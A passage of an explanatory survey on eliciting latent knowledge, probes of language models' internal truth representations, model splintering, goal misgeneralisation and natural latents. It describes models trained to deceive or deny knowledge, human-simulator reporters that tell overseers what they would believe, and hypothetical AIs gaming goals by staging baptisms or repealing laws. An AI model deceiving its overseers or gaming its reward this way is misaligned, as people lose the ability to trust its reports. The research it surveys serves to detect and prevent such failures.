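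People could use AI assistants to extend their understanding, but training may find facts that no process resembling human science could find with a similar amount of computing. They could also adopt whichever network predicts best, but that network might have no variable for diamonds, which would return them to the original problem in Wentworth's dilemma.

### Penalties that might favour the translator

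Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, anything that separates them has to depend on how they work. A regulariser adds a penalty $C$ to the training error of a reporter $r$:

$$L(r)=\text{error}(r)+\lambda\,C(r)$$

With equal errors, training selects whichever reporter has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues try several penalties and look for a counterexample to each.

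Penalising complexity is a natural way to favour the translator, but it works only while the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The length of those definitions depends on the predictor. If it describes a room in terms of solid objects, a rule for counting the people in the room may be fairly short. The rule gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, longer again with atoms, and longer still with fields, while the simulator stays the same size. At some point the penalty starts to favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues grant that this example isn't very realistic, and that physics has a limited number of levels, but other mismatches between models could have the same effect.

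A penalty on computing time is more promising. The simulator has to work through the human's network for every answer, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. However, if the predictor's network has $10^{13}$ variables, the translator may have to read many of them, and the training cases may not require very hard reasoning from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset with hard enough problems could give the translator a lasting advantage.

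The third idea is to penalise reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the final footage last. The simulator needs that footage, but the translator needs only the diamond's position, which the predictor usually computes earlier. The counterexample is a thief who first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. At that point it is certain what people will believe but still uncertain where the diamond will end up. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can finish sooner than an honest one, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

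The Alignment Research Center then invited ideas from others. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says the Center's researchers don't know how to do direct translation. The Center's *ELK prize results* includes an honourable mention for a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one with a safe diamond and one where a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. This penalises pure simulation, but the two worlds will differ in many other ways, and a reporter could earn the reward by responding to any of those differences.

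These counterexamples are deliberately worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if it fails for any plausible way the predictor might work, because they want methods that still work for AIs much more capable than people. Ordinary training might not produce a human simulator, but the counterexamples show that nobody has a reason to be confident that it won't. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at about 50%.

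### Whether easy cases could supply enough information

One response to the Center's report examines what would follow if someone succeeded. It defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of cases that people can label, and returns a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside that set. The second guarantee is weak, but applying the method repeatedly makes it powerful.

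1. Let $B_0$ be the easy cases where people know that the answer is "yes". The method returns a reporter that says "yes" in a set of cases $B_1$, including at least one new case.
2. Neither set contains a mistake, so their union $B_0\cup B_1$ doesn't either.
3. Add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor, and apply the method again.

If it is always possible to find a predictor whose internal state contains something useful about the remaining cases, the process has no reason to stop until its answers are right in every case. (The proof covers only where the process could stop, and does not establish that it gets there.)

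According to the response, this is implausible because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what people want the concept for. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The facts were clear, but the organisers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one according to their goals. A reporter that keeps extending the concept of a diamond will eventually face similar choices. It must either make them as people would or stop extending the concept at the right point. Both seem to require knowledge of people's values, but the training data consisted only of plain factual answers about easy cases. The response concludes that a method with these guarantees is probably impossible, though it derives no formal contradiction.

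A reader replied that a concept doesn't have to cover every case. If a plan takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the AI can choose another plan that keeps the diamond safe in the ordinary sense. People can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without first deciding which arrangements of molecules count as people.

The difficulty is recognising which cases are ambiguous. The response gives the example of a surgical robot that turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its molecules now have the wrong handedness for food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and moving or rotating a dog does it no harm. To recognise that mirroring ruins a dog but not a diamond, a reporter has to know what people value in each. Asking whether the dog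 would be able to eat would reveal the problem, but an owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would have no reason to ask.

Another reader's reply seems stronger. The argument moves from cases where the question has an objective answer, which the reporter can give without knowing anything about values, to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. If the set included the doubtful cases from the start, it was already a very strong assumption that some simple function of a predictor's internal state gets them right. That assumption supplied the missing information about values.

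The repetition also relies on a guarantee that no real method offers. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a wrong "yes", the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. So the argument barely applies to methods that are reliable but not perfect. It also does not rule out having people study a model piece by piece and decide for themselves how to extend their concepts. *Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise proposes a permanent role for people, who would specify which enduring objects there are while the machine inferred the processes those objects take part in.

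### Reading a model's knowledge from its activations

Experimenters have studied the more modest question of whether language models carry information about the truth that their answers don't express. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to give each statement a score. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

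In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They then fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, where the correct answer differs from the model's output, to see which of the two the probes had found.

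The probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between an untruthful probe and a truthful one each method recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC of the probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The best method recovered 89% of this gap. In a harder test, the probes were fitted only to Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested on Bob's hardest quarter. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes predicted what the model was going to say. A separate detector, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. It can flag an answer as unusual without identifying the right one.

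Contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels, was disappointing. It looks for a score under which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. In principle it can learn from hard questions that nobody can label, but when Mallen and colleagues gave it all the questions, it recovered only 15% of the gap, compared with 54% when they gave it Alice's easy ones.

Later studies confirm that models can hold knowledge they don't express. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) could tell if statements were correct given a set of premises. The model answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials and was right in half of them, while a probe on its activations was right in 89.8%. Finding such knowledge doesn't always require access to the activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński,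 Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The techniques that best revealed the fact had the model continue a reply someone else had begun.

None of this shows which of two reporters a probe has found. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces that ambiguity on a small scale. A prompt gives the model a secret, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations could be measuring either. With a rival they are always opposite, so the probe's score for predicting the true value and its score for predicting the called-for answer must add up to exactly 1.

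In a Gemma model that had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time, the probe fitted to conversations with allies scored 0.006 as a detector of truth. Someone who trusted it might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth, but a probe fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The probes fitted to allies did better in two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. In a Llama model under one set of instructions, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals.

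Jayabahu notes that the prompt states the secret, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. Jayabahu also notes that the probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had about twice as much data. A more serious obstacle to applying the remedy to the guarded diamond is that it requires correctly labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and the problem arises because people can't recognise the deceptions that matter most.

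Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. When fitted to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the probes correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier given only the wording did no better than chance. But when fitted only to "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, they were right just 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe presumably detected something like the bigger number coming first, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

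*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes fitted to simple facts also worked on other factual questions but did much worse when the model had to count things, and that probes fitted to single-step arithmetic got worse as the number of steps grew. On some of the counting tasks, a probe fitted to the task itself could find the truth, so the model held the information, but not where the original probe measured. These results weaken the case for training probes on easy questions and relying on their answers to hard ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) attributes such failures to a reliance on superficial resemblance.

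Researchers are still looking for better methods. *MechELK* (2026) aims to verify, using causal tests, that the model itself uses the features a probe relies on. Its benchmarks include quirky models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is, so that people can later ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This again depends on the model extrapolating as intended, since "ideal" could come to mean either the truth or whatever the most careful human would believe.

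All these experiments used models that learned from human writing and tested them on statements that people already understand. They are good evidence that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't express. They provide much less evidence about a model whose ontology has no counterpart to the human concept, which is the case that worried Wentworth and the Center.

### A person, or something that looks like one

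In the person example, a direct translator would recognise someone sitting in a chair by finding the right pattern in the AI's atomic model. A human simulator would predict what a camera would show and report what a viewer would think. The two would give the same answer for an ordinary person in an ordinary room. The commenter atucker proposed reusing the agent's old labels, but this also produces a human simulator if the agent recognises people by their appearance.

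Christiano and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to ask why the thing in the chair looks like a person. Normally, someone looks the same as yesterday because they are the same person and people don't change much in a day. If kidnappers have replaced them with a double, or tiny computers now control their neurons, the thing in the chair looks the same only because somebody made sure of it. An honest reporter must not give the normal explanation in these cases, though it doesn't have to explain how the trick was done. If the reporter really translates what the model knows, this test can rule out a convincing robot, which behavioural tests alone can't do.

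Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid having to settle borderline cases. They want an AI to keep people safe and leave the hard questions to those people's wiser future selves. If it becomes unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the AI should choose a different plan. This works for minds in computers, which an AI can decline to create for now, but less well for embryos and patients in irreversible comas, because they already exist and hospitals have to make decisions about them.

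The Center gives a similar example, in which people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI knows that viruses do. If ten guests catch flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner made them ill, it should say that there was none. In the AI's old model, a saved soul had no effects, so there is no such pattern for a translator to find. A human simulator could still answer. It would report a soul saved whenever a believer who watched the footage would think so, and an AI that acted on those reports could get more souls reported as saved by staging baptisms for the camera.

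## Concepts that split when a model is refined

The two reporters in the guarded vault gave the same answers in every case people could label, and differed only about tricks people couldn't see. Stuart Armstrong thinks many AI safety problems have this form. A goal that was clear enough in one imperfect model of the world becomes ambiguous in a better one, because features that always occurred together in the old model can occur separately in the new one. He calls this model splintering.

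The concept of honour has split over time. In societies that prized it, most people would have said that honour was a single, definite thing. It included a good reputation, obedience to a code of conduct, chastity, a scorn for meanness and a readiness to avenge insults. These went together often enough for one word to cover them, but they no longer do. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an AI to increase people's honour. Today that AI might arrange revenge killings or manage people's reputations, and Homer's instruction would give it no reason to prefer either. Using modern concepts instead would only have postponed the problem, since Armstrong expects those to split too.

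### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong describes a model as three things, $M=(F,E,Q)$. $F$ is a set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or the colour of an object. $E$ is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. $Q$ gives the probability of some features given others. This description covers both the gas laws and a Bayesian network, since each lets someone who knows some facts infer others.

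A new model $M^*=(F^*,E^*,Q^*)$ refines the old one if it covers everything the old one covered and predicts at least as well. A function $q$ takes environments from a part of $E^*$, called $E^*_0$, back to old environments by dropping the new detail. Every old environment has to correspond to at least one new one. The new model's predictions about old environments are then

$$Q^*_0(A\mid B)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(A)\mid q^{-1}(B)\big)$$

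where $A$ and $B$ are sets of old environments and $q^{-1}(A)$ contains all the new environments that $q$ sends into $A$. In a refinement, $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$ by some standard of accuracy and simplicity, which Armstrong leaves open.

The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas and treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds two numbers for each substance, $b$ for the space that its molecules take up and $a$ for the attraction between them:

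$$\Big(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\Big)(V-nb)=nRT$$

For one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. The refined equation gives about 25.2 for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. Here $q$ discards the information about which gas is in the container.

A goal that mentions the volume of a gas can become ambiguous when the model is refined. In the old model, molecules have no size, so the volume of the container is the same as the space the molecules can move in. In the refined model, the mole of carbon dioxide in a 1-litre container has about 0.96 litres to move in, and the goal could refer to either volume. At ordinary pressure, the gas would fill about 25 litres and the two volumes would differ by less than 0.2%, so the choice would hardly matter.

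### When a reward splinters

Let $R$ be a reward function defined on the old environments. A reward function $R^*$ on the new environments extends it if the two agree wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e)=R\big(q(e)\big)\quad\text{for every } e \text{ in } E^*_0$$

Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a robot sorts "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium, from "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. Its supervisor looks only at colour and rewards it for each rube. The robot's model includes all the other features, so it could extend the reward by counting red objects, by counting smooth ones, or by any weighted mixture of the two. As long as every object is a perfect blegg or a perfect rube, these extensions give the same reward, and the reward has not splintered. Then a furry red egg arrives that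 contains vanadium and doesn't glow. Its colour and lack of glow match a rube, but its shape, texture and metal match a blegg.

This definition of an extension is too broad, because it allows "count the red objects, except this new one", which also agrees with all the old data. Any new object would then splinter the reward. Armstrong therefore considers only natural extensions, which are close to the old reward on old cases and have a simple definition in terms of simple features. A reward splinters if it has no natural extension, or if it has several that disagree by more than a small amount. Armstrong admits that "simple" and "close" are vague. What counts as simple also depends on the choice of features, much as the weights on shape and mind depended on the units.

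Extending a reward in several natural steps can hide an ambiguity. Suppose the robot trains only on red cubes and blue eggs, and its first general model includes only colour. The natural extension of the reward to that model is to count red objects. This is still the natural extension when the robot adds shape, so neither step reveals the ambiguity. But if the robot compares the final model directly with the training data, it finds that counting cubes fits just as well as counting red objects. An agent should therefore check each new model against its original data rather than its latest version of the goal.

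Features that never varied in training cause a different problem. An AI that learned to distinguish happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots, since both groups contained only humans and the reward didn't depend on being human. Armstrong considers penalising any departure from the features typical of the training data. Taken literally, that would penalise the AI for acting after its training, so designers would have to list the features that may change, or add robots to the data as negative examples.

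### Why study the step between models

Many formal proposals describe a perfect agent and then look for a practical approximation. Armstrong thinks this approach neglects the move from one imperfect model to the next. AIXI, for example, would go from classical to quantum physics by reweighting its programs, as it does after every observation. Nothing in its calculations would mark this change as one that might affect its goal.

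Armstrong also argues that ethics has no perfect model to approximate, because nobody has a complete moral theory that an engineer could program. People can still often recognise an improvement. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of "all men are created equal", whose writers did not mean it to include votes for women but which led there fairly directly. A single step may also be a much smaller problem than a general theory. If people remove odd objects before the sorting robot sees them, the robot doesn't need a theory of bleggs and only has to deal with the few they miss.

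This is a good reason to study the steps, but it doesn't guarantee that a long series of them will end well. People today approve of where the idea of equality led partly because they grew up with the result.

Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, replied that meeting new inputs is different from changing one's own features, and that no measure of uncertainty will catch every case. The sorting robot illustrates both points. If it records shape, it can detect a red egg as a new combination. If it records only colour, the egg is just another red object, and the robot has no reason to be uncertain about it. It can then discover the problem only by adding a feature and rechecking its old data. Armstrong treats the two kinds of change as a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a new ontology. One formalism can describe the whole range, but a detector that works at one end may be useless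 at the other.

### Keeping several extensions

Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as extending a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The AI generates several extensions that fit its data. If they disagree, it acts cautiously or asks someone.

*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a way to measure the disagreement. Each candidate reward $r$ gets a weight

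$$f(r)=e^{-d(r,R)-c(r)}$$

where $d(r,R)$ is its distance from the labels in the training data and $c(r)$ is its complexity. Let $m(r)$ be the highest expected reward the AI could get if it pursued $r$ alone. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r)-m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

The first term allows a separate plan for each candidate, while the second requires one plan for all of them. Suppose a game-playing agent has two candidates, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", each with weight 0.5 and worth 1 if achieved. If the agent has time to do both, the measure is $1-1=0$. If it can do only one, the measure is $1-0.5=0.5$. If the measure exceeds some threshold, the AI concludes that its reward has splintered.

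The AI's own actions can also separate the features. An AI rewarded for enforcing the law may at first be unable to change the laws. If it becomes powerful enough to change them, it could reach full enforcement by repealing any law that people break.

The measure compares only the candidates the AI has thought of. Armstrong told AXRP that finding a good candidate is harder than choosing one. If an AI trained on videos of happy people is choosing between making more such videos and making real people happy, it has already done the harder part. Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good world model would find the second candidate fairly easily, because real happy people explain the videos far better than, say, stock prices do.

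### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on splintered rewards use CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

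Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the goal it was trained for. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one can by accident.

Their other tests separated different pairs of features. In one, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the learning method. In another, agents earned rewards for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Given twice as many keys as chests, they went on collecting all the keys before opening the remaining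 chests, although the extra keys were useless.

More varied training data greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, even when only 2% of the training levels placed the coin at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But varying the data this way requires someone to know in advance that the coin's position matters.

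In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried concept extrapolation on the same problem. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps. Their algorithm compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on its own estimate of the coin reward.

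| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Maximises the candidate a person picked | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by running into it. Ordinary training adds less than four percentage points to that rate, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. A single choice by a person raises the gain to about 16 points, though the agent still misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The comparison is not quite even, because the last agent practised on the new kind of level and the ordinary one did not. But practice alone would not explain why the last agent turned back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand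 wall. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to find out how it generated the right candidates.

### Images whose features always match

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a similar method for classifiers in full and have published their code. Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could get them all right by looking at either the animal or the background. The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, to minimise

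$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(i,j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(i)$$

The first term is each head's error on the labelled photographs. $I(i,j)$, the mutual information between two heads' answers on new, unlabelled photographs, measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The last term discourages a head from giving the same answer to every new photograph.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could use the same feature as another and reverse its answers on the new photographs. Its answers would then be completely predictable from the other's, so the mutual information would be high. If the new photographs mix animals and backgrounds freely, a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background give nearly independent answers. The method then asks a person to label the photographs on which the heads differ most, such as a cow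 in a desert, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues found that, in tests where the two features always matched in the labelled data, the method outperformed two standard methods that used 128 new labels while using only four itself.

The new photographs determine which features the method separates. Armstrong's team found the same with images of one handwritten digit above another, where the two digits always matched in training. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but any curve of either digit would also distinguish zeros from ones. If the new images pair different digits, the useful candidates are "top" and "bottom". If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates are different. The team also built a benchmark of faces that starts with "happy" written on smiling faces and "sad" on unsmiling ones,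 then includes images where the word and the expression disagree.

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used much smaller systems than today's language models, but the same ambiguity appeared in Jayabahu's 2026 probes of language models. More varied conversations helped, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

### People, statues and patients

*Reward splintering for AI design* gives "human being" as an example of a label for a collection of correlated features. In the data from which the AI learned to value people, everyone had a human shape, a beating heart, an active mind and human parents. Its atomic model can describe these features separately, and each suggests a way to extend the old value. These extensions all assign the same value to someone sitting in a chair, so the AI can value that person fully without deciding which extension is right, an advantage over methods that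 need a complete definition first.

The candidates disagree about statues and about patients in irreversible comas. The AI can detect the disagreement, but it is less clear what acting cautiously would mean. Armstrong and colleagues' agent maximised an average. In the interview Armstrong suggests adding up logarithms, and *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests a smoothed form of the minimum. Suppose there are 100 people and the AI has two candidates, one that counts human shapes and one that counts minds. The table shows the gain from three actions under each rule.

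| Rule | Make ten statues | Save one person | Keep one coma patient alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two counts | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of their logarithms | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Smaller of the two counts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rules rank ten statues above one person. The third avoids this mistake but gives no weight to the patient's life. Armstrong describes cautious combination as a placeholder. No rule of this kind can distinguish a statue from a patient when both have a human shape and no active mind.

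Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, raised a more basic objection. If someone has always wanted more money in the bank, the data are also consistent with their wanting less once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. A compromise between that extension of the person's values and the ordinary one would give the AI no goal, because the two are exact opposites. Armstrong answered that odd extensions tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. Filan asked why the ordinary extension and its reverse would not cancel out too. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity and to people's preferences about how their values should develop, which the AI would also have to learn.

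Asking people would quickly settle the question of statues, but it would settle less about comas and embryos, because people disagree about them and their answers may depend on how the AI asks. "Should we let this patient die?" and "Should we keep this body going?" could get different answers from the same person. If the AI can predict both answers, it chooses its own goal when it chooses the question. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative questions, but concedes that a sufficiently capable AI could eventually get any answer without breaking any rule against such questions, and would have to rely on its own judgement. Armstrong calls asking people a stopgap for current systems.

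The medical definition of death has already changed in this way. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went with every other sign of death. The usual definition is now brain death, and it would have to change again if doctors learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that kept the old definition and arrested heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. With a detailed model of the body, such an AI could have noticed that a stopped heart and permanent unresponsiveness no longer went together, and asked which one mattered before arresting anyone.

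The AI that counted saved souls might get no such warning. If its data recorded only baptisms, counting baptisms would be the only natural way to extend its goal to a world without souls, so the AI would find no disagreement and carry on baptising people. If the data also recorded what believers hoped salvation would bring, such as comfort or a reunion with the dead, the AI would have several ways to extend the goal and a reason to stop and ask.

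## Concepts that different models are guaranteed to share

An agent that watches for splintered concepts finds an ambiguity only after its model has changed. If it knew beforehand which of its concepts every better model must contain, it could state its goals in those terms from the start. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many such concepts exist, because a wide variety of minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite the way babies learn words as evidence. A baby learns a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out every wrong meaning, so it must have most of the candidate concepts before hearing the word.

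Evidence like this suggests that minds tend to agree, but an agent can't tell from it when to rely on that agreement. Two models can make the same predictions and still have completely different internals. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for a condition that guarantees a concept can be translated between models. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents this condition as a way to connect the internals of a neural network's model with those of a person's, which would help with the pointers problem.

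### Two conditions on a concept

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two chunks, some distance apart, of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. The temperature $\Lambda$ has two useful properties.

The first is mediation. Once someone knows the temperature, the state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

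The second is redundancy, which means that either chunk alone is enough to work out the temperature:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a quantity that someone already knows has an entropy of zero.

A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant. Many variables are only one of these. The complete state of the first chunk is a mediator, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second chunk. Whether the gas is above freezing point is redundant, but it isn't a mediator, because the two chunks also have the same exact temperature.

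Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. The exact case has a short proof. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and let $R$ be redundant, so that $R=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$. Once the value of $\Lambda$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both are equal to $R$, so $R$ is independent of itself and can have only one value for each value of $\Lambda$.

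If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

$$H(R\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the two observations still share once $\Lambda$ is known.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which is the side that came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. Both batches usually have the same median, so the median is nearly redundant. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so for the 6% or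 so of possible biases nearest to fair, the median could easily be either side.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within $0+2\times0.058\approx0.12$ bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and contributes no error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, about a third of the general bound.

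### What a guaranteed translation requires

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent variable that fully explains how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are connected. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is determined by any mediator Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, because $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and anything else, and he could use $X_2$ for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so they have the same concept.

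Alice and Bob can also be one agent before and after a change of model. The earlier agent doesn't know what the new model will contain. But if its concept is a natural latent over observations that both models predict alike, and the new model fully explains how those observations are connected, then the new model's variables determine the old concept. For Yudkowsky's species that valued warmth, any physics that explained why thermometers at both ends of a bath agree would have to include something equivalent to temperature.

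An agent that only wants its old values to survive needs less than a natural latent. The proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's variable and the mediation of Bob's, so a concept such as "above freezing point" carries over to the new model as reliably as temperature does. The theorem requires Alice's variable to be a mediator only because it assumes that each agent's variables explain the whole connection.

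### When the new model makes different predictions

The assumption that both models make the same predictions covers only the two chosen sets of observations, so it can hold even though agents usually change models because the old one got something wrong. For example, AIXI-atomic's programmers could have tied "diamond" to the hardness and sparkle of different parts of a stone. Nuclear physics and classical chemistry make almost the same predictions about those, but very different ones about uranium.

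The theorem requires exact agreement, but new theories seldom agree exactly with the ones they replace. General relativity predicts that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and it makes smaller corrections for the other planets.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two models can approximately agree and still have very different natural latents. In its example, a channel takes in a random million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the channel delivers the message perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken and delivers unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, or one in $10^{15}$. In Alice's model, the message is a natural latent that carries a million bits. In Bob's, the input and output have practically nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents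 satisfy the conditions for being natural to within about a billionth of a bit. They differ by a million bits, even though the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models is only about 50 bits in either direction.

Readers of the post questioned whether this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could settle which of two theories of the brain is right, and that this should change how researchers divide up the subject. Another thought that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds and that the divergence is a poor measure of how similar they are. Both points seem right, but the first does little to help an agent whose values use the old concepts. An agent could easily receive fifty bits of evidence in an afternoon.

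The post also describes a partial fix, which constructs each agent's latent variable by a fixed procedure that draws a new value for each observation given all the others. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values of the latent variable are likely, but they differ by only about 100 bits on what a given value implies about the messages. The general bound gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

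For simple concepts, a stricter notion of approximate agreement avoids the problem. Suppose that in the old model a yes-or-no concept gets the same answer from either of two observations in 999 cases out of 1,000, and that the two models never differ by more than 0.001 in the probability of any event. In the new model, the two answers then agree in at least 998 cases out of 1,000, so a new model that fully explains the connection between the observations still determines the concept to within 0.021 bits. Alice and Bob far exceed the allowed difference in probability, because one gives a probability of nearly 1 to "the output matches the input" and the other gives it nearly 0.

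### How much two noisy views can share

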